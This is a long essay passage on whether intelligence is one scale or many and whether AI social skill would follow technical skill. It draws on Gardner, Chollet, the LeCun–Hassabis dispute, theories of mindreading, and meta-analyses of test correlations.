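Suppose a typical person scores 5 in mathematics and 5 in social tasks, while three versions of an AI system score 8 and 1, then 9 and 3, then 9 and 7. The last version beats the person at both, but no version has a similar balance of abilities to the person's. If both scores count equally, the system's average passes 5 between the first and second versions. If mathematics gets only a quarter of the weight, the average passes 5 between the second and third. The date on which AI reached "human level" therefore depends on how the abilities are weighted.

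Schneider's argument matters for safety because people who wait for a human-like machine as a warning sign might never see one. But the argument is compatible with a single scale of intelligence. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, climbers can take different paths up a mountain, but each must pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts a continuum of intelligence and also expects the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Rejecting the single scale requires Chilson and Schwitzgebel's further claim that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

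Schneider suggests that AI might always be worse than people at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality. If so, a system could be far ahead of us in technical ability but still behind us in part of social intelligence.

### Gardner's eight intelligences

The best-known theory of multiple intelligences, which the psychologist Howard Gardner introduced in 1983, is about people. It now names eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body), naturalistic (skill in recognising and classifying things in nature), interpersonal (close to social intelligence) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Davis, Christodoulou and colleagues, including Gardner, write that someone strong in one intelligence will not necessarily be comparably strong in another. They give the example of a person with high spatial intelligence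 and moderate or low interpersonal intelligence.

Stated that way, the claim is hardly controversial, because even a correlation of 0.70 leaves room for many people with uneven abilities. Gardner's full theory makes the stronger claim that the intelligences are independent. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (Waterhouse, 2023) quotes Gardner and a co-author as writing that significant correlations between good measures of the intelligences would invalidate their supposed independence.

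Visser ran such a test in *Beyond g*, giving 200 people two measures of each of the eight abilities and a test of general cognitive ability. The measures formed a positive manifold and produced a large general factor. Every purely cognitive test correlated with general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not.

Gardner replied that most of the tests relied on language and logic, so they kept measuring the same two intelligences. This objection is reasonable in principle, since a written test of social skill is partly a reading test. But Visser had included nonverbal measures for most of the abilities. She and her co-authors also asked Gardner to supply measures, and according to Waterhouse nobody has yet produced standard ones. Gardner's claim that the intelligences are independent is hard to defend if he rejects the available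 tests and offers no others.

Waterhouse also describes a study in which 294 children completed tasks designed for Gardner's theory and a conventional set of aptitude tests. Scores on the Gardner-based tasks formed a single factor, which suggests that his intelligences are not independent. But that factor was separate from the one behind the conventional tests, and no general factor covered both, so a simple theory of *g* does not easily explain the results either.

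Supporters have looked for evidence in the brain instead. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matches more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences and reports distinct patterns of activity that fit them. Waterhouse answers that nobody has directly tested for separate brain systems, and that the brain's networks each serve many functions. Even if the patterns are real, they do not show that the intelligences are independent. Running and jumping use the muscles differently, but people who are good at one still tend to be good at the other.

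Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper is weak where it cites Gardner to question whether general intelligence is real. Their case is stronger for machines, because it requires only that abilities that correlate in humans need not correlate the same way in a mind with a different design and history.

### Skill and learning

Gardner divides intelligence by subject, while the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire one. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that tests of skill alone can mislead, because engineers can give a system skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of practice.

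Chess is his main example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. We are therefore right to take the person's skill as a sign of intelligence. A chess program may have its skill because programmers put it there, in which case the skill mostly reflects the programmers' intelligence.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose one system solves 80% of a new kind of puzzle after 10 examples. Another solves 20% after 10 examples and 95% after 10 million. The second system scores higher after all its training, but Chollet's definition favours the first.

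Systems with similar scores can be very different. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to test this kind of learning. It found that systems of similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on Chollet, but his work does not clearly support their view. He wants a measure that permits fair comparisons between people and machines, as do defenders of the single scale. A mind that learns everything efficiently would tend to become good at many things, which could explain why human abilities are correlated. But Chollet's measure applies to a range of tasks that someone has to choose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general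 intelligence. A system that learns abstract puzzles from a few examples might need far more practice to learn to calm an angry customer.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat skill and learning ability as two more dimensions, with no correct way to weigh one against the other. Whether or not they are right, Chollet's distinction between the two matters for whether social ability comes with technical ability. Great technical skill in a person suggests a general ability to learn, but in a machine it may mostly reflect how much technical training the machine had. In that case, it is weak evidence of how well the machine would learn to deal with people.

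### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was then leaving Meta. Hassabis runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The news site The Decoder quotes both men in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

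LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because we cannot remember and search enough possible moves.

Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains are general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

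Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, set out LeCun's side in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not especially hard to write a program that plays much better. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains could in principle compute anything, with limited time, memory and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

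Imagine a panel of ten lights, each on or off, and a rule that sorts every combination of lights into "yes" or "no". There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and each can go either way, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Even in this small case, no brain could learn more than a minute fraction of the rules. But nearly all of them have no pattern, so any brain or machine could learn them only by memorising every answer. Because this limit applies to every possible mind, it does not show that people are more specialised than other minds.

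Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines, by contrast, makes generality too easy to achieve. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer could compute anything computable, but nobody thinks it is as intelligent as a person. His point that humans invented chess and aircraft is better evidence of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks we evolved to address, but our ancestors never had to design a 747. Either that range is very wide, or people can go well beyond it.

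Much of the disagreement is about the word "general". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* notes that LeCun denies there is such a thing as AGI but expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly propose aiming for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do. One can therefore think that no mind is truly general and still expect machines to surpass us in every domain.

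### Can many dimensions rule out a superhuman machine?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly drew a stronger conclusion in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that because intelligence is not a single dimension, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence with the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Every living species, including bacteria, has an equally long line of ancestors, so none is more evolved than another. He says there is likewise no evidence that a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla belong in any particular order of intelligence. He adds that squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. The comparison with evolution proves less than he suggests, because species with equally long ancestries can still be ranked on a given ability,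 as a cheetah and a tortoise can be on speed.

He also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". His reason is the engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will lose to specialised machines at each task. He points out that machines as a group have long outdone people at physical work, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

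The reply *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every professional centre fielder is far better than the author at all of these skills, and so is clearly the better player. A machine that outdid people in every dimension of intelligence would just as clearly be smarter than people.

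This defeats Kelly's claim that the concept is meaningless. It is the same dominance defence of the single scale, which works without weights. Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better than humans also depends on the concept, since he can't make that prediction without knowing what doing everything better would mean.

His point about trade-offs does not support the prediction. Suppose a person has 100 units of mental resources and spreads them evenly over ten tasks, so that each gets 10. A machine with 300 units can put 30 into each. It will beat the person at all ten tasks, even though at each one it will lose to a specialised machine that puts all 300 units into that task, as the engineering rule implies. Trade-offs limit what one can do with a fixed amount of resources, and a machine need not have the same amount as a brain. A single AI system can also include many specialised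 parts or call on other programs. If it hands chess problems to a chess program and arithmetic to a calculator, it is no longer obvious that the machines count only "as a class".

A reader's comment under the CITP post raises a better objection. We know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but we have no comparable list for intelligence. This makes it hard to establish that a machine has surpassed people in every dimension, because there may be dimensions nobody has thought to test, but it doesn't rule out such a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more cautious than Kelly. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as our design differs from that of AI.

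The argument from arbitrary weights still holds after the baseball example, because neither a brilliant hitter who throws badly nor a brilliant thrower who hits badly dominates the other, so ranking them requires choosing weights. Comparing a machine with people poses the same problem until the machine leads in every dimension. According to the CITP post, if machine intelligence remains multidimensional, it will surpass ours gradually, one dimension at a time, rather than at a single moment. Machines could then surpass people at mathematics years before they surpass them at persuasion or at comforting a friend, or the other way round.

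## Two theories of social intelligence

According to one theory, social intelligence is a specialised ability, with its own mechanism that evolution or training has fitted to one kind of problem. According to the other, people understand each other with the same general intelligence they use to understand engines and solve equations. Whether machines surpass people at mathematics long before they surpass them at persuasion depends partly on which theory is right.

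A woman notices that a colleague has gone quiet in a meeting and concludes that she has offended him. On the first theory, the mental machinery she used would be little help in working out why a pump has lost pressure. On the second, both are the same kind of problem, inferring a hidden cause from visible effects, so someone who is good at one should become good at the other, given some interest and practice.

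### An intellect for living in groups

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) began *The social function of intellect* with a puzzle about apes. They reason impressively in the laboratory, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning power on a practical problem. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with sticks, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying one another. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play. Evolution rarely maintains abilities that far exceed an animal's needs, so he looked for another use for the apes' intelligence.

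Humphrey concluded that apes need intelligence to deal with other apes. Unlike a termite mound, a rival can change its plans in response to what a chimpanzee does. Each member of a group gains from keeping the group together and from outmanoeuvring the others, so it has to think several moves ahead, like a chess player. If the better schemers leave more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals, and selection for intelligence continues. Humphrey expected this to stop only when social life took up too much time, since an animal that spends half its day socialising has to be twice as productive in the other half.

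His view only partly fits the theory that social intelligence is specialised. He thought that essentially the same intelligence later produced philosophy and science, and that a good test of social skill would also test high-level intelligence. An ability can evolve for one purpose and serve many others, as fingers that evolved to grip branches can play the piano.

Humphrey did expect social life to leave people with a habit of treating things like people. They bargain with the weather through prayer, and a gambler who keeps losing on red goes on betting on it as if the wheel will eventually give in. The habit may sometimes have been useful. A gardener who keeps adjusting to how her plants respond is having something like a conversation with them, and Humphrey suspected that agriculture and chemistry began with this kind of misapplied social thinking.

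### A mechanism for thinking about minds

The psychologist Alan Leslie (2000) gives the example of a two-year-old who watches her mother talk to a banana. A child who could represent only behaviour would find this baffling, but two-year-olds understand that the mother is pretending the banana is a telephone. Leslie proposes that the brain has a theory-of-mind mechanism, which records an agent (mother), an attitude (pretends) and a proposition ("this is a telephone"). The proposition can be false without confusing the child about what bananas are.

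Beliefs fit the same format. *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?* (Baron-Cohen, 1998) gives the example of a burglar called Fred, who lifts a Picasso off the wall because he thinks the safe is behind it. We can follow his reasoning whether or not the safe is there.

Scholl and Leslie (1999), in *Modularity, Development and ‘Theory of Mind’*, describe this mechanism as a module, a part of the mind that exchanges only limited information with the rest. Vision is the standard example. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even after you have measured them, because what you know does not reach the visual system. Scholl and Leslie claim that theory of mind has a specific innate basis, meaning that its core processes work only on minds and its essential character comes from our genes. The claim covers only the basic concepts of belief, desire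 and pretence, so cultures can still disagree about witchcraft or karma.

Most three-year-olds fail false-belief tests, which is odd if the concept of belief is innate. *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'* (Leslie, Friedman and German, 2004) explains these failures with a second process, which chooses among the beliefs that the mechanism suggests. Most everyday beliefs are true, so the default guess is that Sally believes what the child knows. To answer correctly, the child has to suppress that guess, and young children are bad at suppressing things.

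A harder version of the test supports this. Sally wants to put a piece of fish under one of two boxes, but not the one with a sick kitten under it. While she is away, the kitten moves to the other box. She will therefore avoid the box that is now empty and go to the one where the kitten is. Only about 35% of four- and five-year-olds who pass the standard test get this right, although they clearly understand false beliefs. In one experiment, asking for the *first* place Sally would try raised the pass rate from 25% to 71%. These results do not show that the concept is innate, though.

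Baron-Cohen thinks less is innate. He proposes that infants start with simpler mechanisms, from which a theory of mind develops. Some draw their attention to goal-directed movement and to eyes, and another detects whether they and someone else are attending to the same thing. He argues that a single general learning mechanism cannot easily explain why some people, including some autistic people, excel at physics or mathematics but struggle socially.

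### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

Michael Tomasello and his colleagues try to explain why humans have technology and institutions while apes do not. In *The Gap is Social*, Tomasello and Moll (2010) reject the obvious explanation that we have bigger brains and are better at everything. They say that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would still have the human adaptation for absorbing culture but, with no culture to absorb, would think much like an ape.

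Tomasello and Moll argue that no individual is clever enough to invent mathematics or a ship from nothing. Each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it. They therefore see the ability to learn from others and work with them, which they call shared intentionality, as the crucial thing that sets humans apart. People who share an intention have a joint goal, understand each other's roles and help each other when needed. Humphrey emphasised outwitting rivals rather than this kind of cooperation.

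Even pointing depends on this ability. If a stranger in a hardware shop points at a bucket, you probably won't know what he means, but if a friend who is helping you look for a bucket points at one, you will understand at once because you are searching together. Tomasello and Moll argue that infants can use this kind of shared context from about 14 months.

If the difference between humans and apes is cultural, as the hypothesis holds, small children who have not yet been to school should be well ahead of apes on social tasks and about level on physical ones. If humans simply have more general intelligence, these children should outdo apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-olds.

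If the hypothesis is right, technical ability in humans depends on social ability, because nobody learns calculus or metalworking without help from others. A machine's technical ability need not depend on social ability, because its developers can give it the written results of human cooperation, and it can learn calculus from them without ever having shared a goal with anyone.

### General intelligence applied to people

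The psychologist David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, argued in 1958 that social intelligence is general intelligence applied to social situations, rather than a separate ability. He was responding to psychologists who took one of his tests as a measure of social intelligence. The test asked people to put pictures in order so that they told a story, often about a social situation.

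Yudkowsky reaches a similar position by a different argument. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he objects to people who equate intelligence with book learning and then say that success also takes social skill. He replies that social skills also reside in the brain, and that chimpanzees lack the intelligence to become chief executives. On his view, charm and persuasion are products of intelligence in the broad sense, so it would be a mistake to picture a highly intelligent AI as a brilliant but awkward professor.

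This is a good reason to think a machine could be charming, but a weak reason to think a machine good at engineering will be. Vision and memory for names are also products of the brain, and many people have one without the other. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a strong enough general reasoner could study people the way an engineer studies bridges, and so acquire any social skill it lacks. That seems possible in principle. But the reasoner would need evidence about people and a reason to collect it, and in a live conversation it would have to apply what it had learned within seconds.

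### The child as a scientist

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman explain how general learning could produce an understanding of minds. In their view, known as the theory-theory, a child works out that people have beliefs much as a scientist infers a hidden cause. The child has a theory of why people act as they do, finds that it makes bad predictions, and eventually replaces it.

Chandra and colleagues describe a 2006 computer model of this change. The learner starts with a simple theory that people pursue their goals according to how the world really is. A rival theory adds beliefs, which depend on what a person has seen. The learner at first considers this theory less likely because it is more complicated, but it better predicts what people do when they are mistaken.

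To illustrate the switch with invented numbers, suppose the child starts out thinking the simple theory is 20 times as likely as the one with beliefs. Then she sees her father look for his keys in a drawer after her mother has moved them elsewhere. This had an 80% chance under the belief theory, but only 20% under the simple theory, where it would be a careless slip. The simple theory's lead therefore falls by a factor of four, to 5 to 1. A second such event cuts it to 1.25 to 1, and after a third the belief theory leads by 3.2 to 1.

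Defenders of modules find the comparison with science implausible. Leslie and colleagues note that electrons and the genetic code also have effects that are visible every hour of the day, but no preschooler discovers them. Scholl and Leslie add that scientists agree only after long debate, whereas children everywhere seem to arrive at the same basic concepts at roughly the same age without debate.

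Neither objection is decisive. A child gets far more useful evidence about beliefs than about electrons, and often hears adults say "think" and "know". General learners in different cultures could also reach the same understanding, because people everywhere have faces, eyes and goals, and so provide much the same evidence.

The theory-theory also gives less reason than Wechsler's view to expect social intelligence to come with technical ability. On this theory, the method of learning is general, but people can only build a theory of minds from evidence about minds, so a gifted physicist who has paid little attention to people may have a poor theory of them.

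### Learned as reading is learned

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes agrees that theory of mind, which she calls mindreading, is specialised, but denies that it is innate. In *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014), she and the neuroscientist Chris Frith compare it to reading print. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for reading it. Adults teach children to read, and Heyes thinks children learn to think about minds in the same way, from adults who explain behaviour by talking about what people think and want.

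The comparison weakens a common argument for innateness. Scholl and Leslie list the usual signs of a module, such as handling one kind of input, working fast, running whether or not we want it to, and being lost to brain damage while other abilities survive. Reading has all these signs. A skilled reader cannot look at a word without reading it, and some people can no longer read after a stroke but still speak normally. An ability can evidently become specialised through practice, and Scholl and Leslie acknowledge that a module need not be innate.

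Some evidence suggests that experience matters. Baron-Cohen mentions that blind children can be late to develop a theory of mind, and that birth order makes a difference. Tomasello and Moll likewise think that understanding false beliefs takes several years of conversation, in which children learn from misunderstandings and requests for clarification that other people think differently.

The main evidence on the other side comes from infants. Leslie and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15-month-olds looked longer, as if surprised, when someone with a false belief about an object's location searched where it really was. Children that young have had little conversation. Heyes has replied that the infants may just be reacting to whatever looks new in the scene.

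If Heyes is right, a social skill can be specialised and still be learned from text. In novels, letters and advice columns, people often explain each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. A language model trained to predict such writing might acquire a theory of mind from it, perhaps with internal mechanisms dedicated to it. Text would be a poorer source for skills that depend on timing, tone of voice or facial expression. The model would also learn from other people's conversations, whereas a child has its own misunderstandings corrected.

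Even if theory of mind is innate in humans, a machine could still learn it, because it may get the ability in a different way than children do. But the module theory suggests that learning it could be hard without a suitable starting point.

### What a formal theory of mind contains

These theories are hard to compare while "theory of mind" remains a loose phrase. Chandra and colleagues make it exact with memo, the small programming language in which Zoe could not simply go to wherever Ali was. Its main statements are:

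- *chooses*: an agent picks one of several options, and is more likely to pick those with higher utility, a number for how good an option is after subtracting its costs.
- *wants*: the agent has a goal.
- *knows*: the agent has correct access to some fact.
- *thinks*: the agent has its own model of the world, which may be wrong and may include models of other people's thoughts.
- *observes*: the agent sees something and updates its beliefs.

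Removing *thinks* and *observes* from the language gives something close to a three-year-old's theory of mind. In one well-known test, a child finds a pencil in a sweets box and has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to be in it. The full language predicts that the friend will expect sweets. The reduced language can only represent the friend as having access to the truth, so it predicts that he will expect a pencil, which is also what three-year-olds predict.

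The language can also infer mental states from actions. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Travis lives in San Diego and decides to visit his friend Rachel at the University of California. He looks up which campus she attends, then buys a plane ticket. Their program infers where he thinks she studies. A simplified version with only two campuses can also infer a desire, namely whether he cares more about a quick trip or a cheap one.

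1. List the combinations of belief and desire. There are four, and each starts with a 25% chance.
2. Give driving and flying a utility under each combination. The two quick-trip rows below use the paper's numbers, and the cheap-trip rows are invented.
3. Turn the utilities into probabilities. The chance of an option is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its utility. In the first row, flying has a chance of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *e*¹), or 98%.
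4. Divide each chance of flying by the sum of all four. This is Bayes' rule for combinations that start out equally likely.

| Travis thinks she is at | He wants | Utility of driving | Utility of flying | Chance he would fly | Chance of this combination, given the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | a quick trip | 1 | 5 | 98% | 78% |
| Berkeley | a cheap trip | 2 | 1 | 27% | 21% |
| Irvine | a quick trip | 4 | −2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
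| Irvine | a cheap trip | 4 | −4 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

After seeing the ticket, we can be 99.8% sure that Travis thinks Rachel is at Berkeley, and about 79% sure that he wants a quick trip. The ticket is much better evidence of his belief because hardly anyone would fly from San Diego to Irvine, whatever they wanted.

People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), people played a treasure hunt in which they could either move or watch another player who knew the map better. A model that inferred the other player's goal and belief together, and weighed the downside of watching, predicted how long people watched with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. Versions without the mental-state reasoning did considerably worse.

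The Travis example also bears on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's old objection to modules. He argued that any fact might be relevant to what someone believes, so a sealed-off system could not work out people's beliefs. Chandra and colleagues answer by keeping the two kinds of knowledge separate. Memo contains nothing about campuses or plane tickets. In their demonstration, a language model supplies those facts and writes the program, and memo then makes the inference. When they asked whether it is faster to drive from Boston to Dartmouth or to Yale, the language model used ordinary code instead of memo.

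So a mind could have a specialised system and still need general knowledge to use it well. General reasoning depends less on a specialised system, because anything written in memo can also be written in a general-purpose language. The specialised language mainly saves work and prevents mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues wrote the faulty Zoe program in a more general language, it ran and gave her a nearly 100% chance of finding Ali, even though she did not know where he was. A strong general reasoner could learn to avoid such errors, but the language would not prevent them.

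### What the theories predict

Heyes's view has a separate column because she agrees with the module theory that social intelligence is specialised, and with the theory-theory that it is learned. Most of these theorists were explaining people and apes, so the predictions for AI are inferences from their views.

| | Specialised and innate | Specialised but learned | General intelligence applied to people |
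|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Species that are equally good at physical problems can differ greatly in social skill | Only animals that learn from skilled elders develop a rich theory of mind | Species that are better at physical problems are also better at social ones |
| People | Basic concepts appear at similar ages everywhere, and either ability can fail alone | Timing depends on conversation and teaching, and either ability can fail alone | Social and technical scores correlate strongly, and gaps reflect interest or practice |
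| AI systems | Technical progress brings little social skill unless developers build or train it in | Social skill depends on how much social material and feedback the training includes | Social skill rises with technical ability, even without extra social training |

Humphrey also predicted that animal species with more complex societies would be more intelligent in general. He admitted that wolves, which have complex societies, and orangutans, which have simple ones, might be exceptions, and that there was no agreed way to measure either social complexity or intelligence.

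Some results would fit more than one theory. A newer language model has usually seen more text of every kind and is also better at reasoning, so if its social and technical scores are both higher, either general intelligence or learned social skill could be the reason. Training a model much further on mathematics and code, without adding social material, would be more informative. The model should also get better at understanding people if social skill is general intelligence applied to them, but should improve very little at this if social skill is specialised, whether innate or learned.

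## What human test scores show

Psychologists have more than a century of test scores with which to check how closely social and technical ability go together in people.

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found that children's results in seemingly unrelated school subjects were positively correlated, a pattern called the positive manifold, and proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. L. L. Thurstone later argued for a set of distinct abilities instead, such as verbal skill and spatial reasoning. According to Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, the dispute lasted so long because the average correlation between abilities was about 0.30 to 0.50. Correlations close to 1 would have settled it in Spearman's favor, and correlations close to 0 in Thurstone's.

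In 1993, after re-analysing more than 460 sets of test scores, the psychologist John Carroll published a compromise model with three levels. It has narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and *g* at the top. For example, mental rotation and imagining how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened are narrow skills within the broad ability of visuospatial processing. Current versions of the model list 10 to 15 broad abilities.

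### How stable the general factor is

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the main component of a set of mental tests, called *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The share differs from test to test and equals the square of the test's loading, which is its correlation with *g*. For example, *g* accounts for about two thirds of the variation in scores on a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.81, and about a tenth on a test of tracing a path through a grid of dots, which has a loading of 0.31.

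Both loadings come from *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004), which tested whether *g* depends on the tests used. The study used scores from 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart, on 42 tests from three batteries. Different psychologists had designed the batteries, with different ideas about which abilities matter. One emphasised verbal knowledge, for instance, and another visualising patterns. Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each battery. The correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the result with five batteries.

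This answers part of the worry that *g* is an accident of test selection. But *g* alone does not fully explain the scores. Johnson and colleagues found that a model with a general factor for each battery and no broad abilities beneath it fitted the scores clearly worse than one that included them. They write that the part of people's scores outside *g* is substantial and measurable, and that nobody should dismiss it as noise.

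The three batteries also contained almost nothing social. One of them normally includes a test of social perception, but the researchers left it out to save time. The closest to a social test was probably Wechsler's picture-story task, which some psychologists had considered a measure of social intelligence. Its loading on *g* was only 0.39, the third lowest of the 42, so *g* accounted for about 15% of its variation. The other 85% includes chance errors, so we can't assume it is social skill. Still, the near-perfect agreement is between batteries that mostly test reasoning, memory, words, numbers and shapes. Carroll remarked that a general factor partly reflects the tests that go into it, and we can't tell from these results what *g* would look like if half the tests had been about people.

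### Correlations without a general capacity

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that real test scores could arise as in the example of the processes *p*, *q* and *r*, but from many more processes. Suppose a mind has 100 small, equally important processes that vary independently from person to person. Each test uses 50 of them, picked at random, and the score is their sum. On average, two such tests share 25 processes. Half of the processes behind each score are then shared, so the tests correlate at about 0.5.

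The main component of fourteen tests of this kind would account for about 54% of the variation, which is within the usual range for people. Yet it is very unlikely that any of the 100 processes would play a part in all fourteen tests.

Thomson's model also reproduces the agreement between batteries. The total score on fourteen such tests will correlate at about 0.93 with the total on fourteen different ones. Factor analysis removes what is specific to each test, which brings the figure close to 1. Both totals estimate how good a person's 100 processes are on average. Johnson and colleagues see their result as strong evidence of a common underlying component of intelligence, but Thomson would have expected about the same result.

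Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, attributes the correlations to how children develop. Abilities may start out unrelated and then strengthen one another. A child who knows many words can follow an explanation of a puzzle, and a child who is good at puzzles can work out what an unfamiliar word must mean. In a simplified version, a child has two independent talents, and every point of skill in one eventually adds a quarter of a point to the other. The adult skills will then correlate at 0.47, even though no single capacity produces both.

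Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's account, but adds that the widely used processes of attention and control can act as a bottleneck. Someone who keeps losing track of the question will do badly on both spatial and verbal puzzles, however good their spatial and verbal processes are.

Krakauer notes that all three theories accept *g* as a statistical regularity but deny that it is a cause. The positive manifold is consistent with these theories and with Spearman's, but they make different predictions about a new kind of test. If *g* is a capacity that every mental task uses heavily, a good test of social skill should correlate with technical tests about as strongly as those tests correlate with one another. On Thomson's view, the correlation depends on how many processes the two kinds of test share. On the mutualist view, it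 depends on how much technical and social skills help each other develop, and it is not obvious that learning algebra makes a child much better at comforting a friend.

### Where social ability falls

Bryan and Mayer's meta-analysis is the most direct test. It pooled 87 studies with 24,627 participants and divided mental tests into three groups. People-centred tests cover social intelligence, emotional intelligence and personal intelligence (reasoning about personalities, including one's own). Thing-centred tests cover numbers, shapes and abstract patterns, so they are the closest match to technical ability. Mixed tests, such as vocabulary and reading, concern both people and things. The meta-analysis included only tests with right and wrong answers, which excluded questionnaires that ask people to rate their own social skills.

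These are the average correlations, after a correction for measurement error:

| | People-centred | Mixed | Thing-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Thing-centred | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

All the figures are positive, so people-centred tests belong to the positive manifold. But the correlation of 0.29 between people-centred and thing-centred tests is the lowest in the table. In an earlier meta-analysis of 60 articles, Bryan and Mayer (2020) found correlations of 0.52 to 0.66 among broad abilities in general.

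The difference between correlations of 0.29 and 0.74 is large in practice. People who score 2 standard deviations above average on one thing-centred test are in about the top 2%. On average, they will do better than about 93% of people on another thing-centred test, but better than only about 72% on a people-centred test.

The figures also suggest that people-centred tests have something in common besides *g*. If *g* were all that any of these tests shared, each thing-centred test would have a loading of about 0.86, because two of them correlate at 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74). Each people-centred test would have a loading of about 0.34, because it correlates with a thing-centred test at 0.29 (0.86 × 0.34 = 0.29). Two people-centred tests should then correlate at about 0.12 (0.34 × 0.34), but they correlate at 0.43. Thing-centred tests may also share something besides *g*, which would lower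 their loadings on *g* and raise the prediction. But the prediction would reach 0.43 only if *g* accounted for as little as 20% of the variation in thing-centred scores.

The common element may not be social skill. Two tests that both show photographs of faces will correlate partly because some people are better at studying photographs. Even within the people-centred group, tests of social intelligence correlated with tests of emotional intelligence at only 0.23, no more strongly than with thing-centred tests. In *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024) gave 207 young adults several theory-of-mind tasks and found that most of the links between the tasks were very weak. So social ability may not be a single scale either.

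### Reading eyes, voices and stories

The best-studied single test is Reading the Mind in the Eyes. The test-taker looks at photographs of people's eyes and picks one of four words for what each person is thinking or feeling. When Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues introduced the current version in 2001, they found no significant correlation between scores and IQ and suggested that the skill was independent of general intelligence.

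Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Eyes and IQ*, combined 77 results from 3,583 people to check whether skill at the eyes test is independent of IQ. The correlation was 0.24, with a margin of error from 0.19 to 0.29. The two are therefore related, but IQ accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people's scores (0.24 squared). The correlation was the same for verbal and nonverbal IQ tests, which is surprising because the eyes test asks people to choose between words. Baker and colleagues also mention that humanities students have outscored physical science students on the eyes test. That could reflect ability, but people may also choose subjects that suit their interests.

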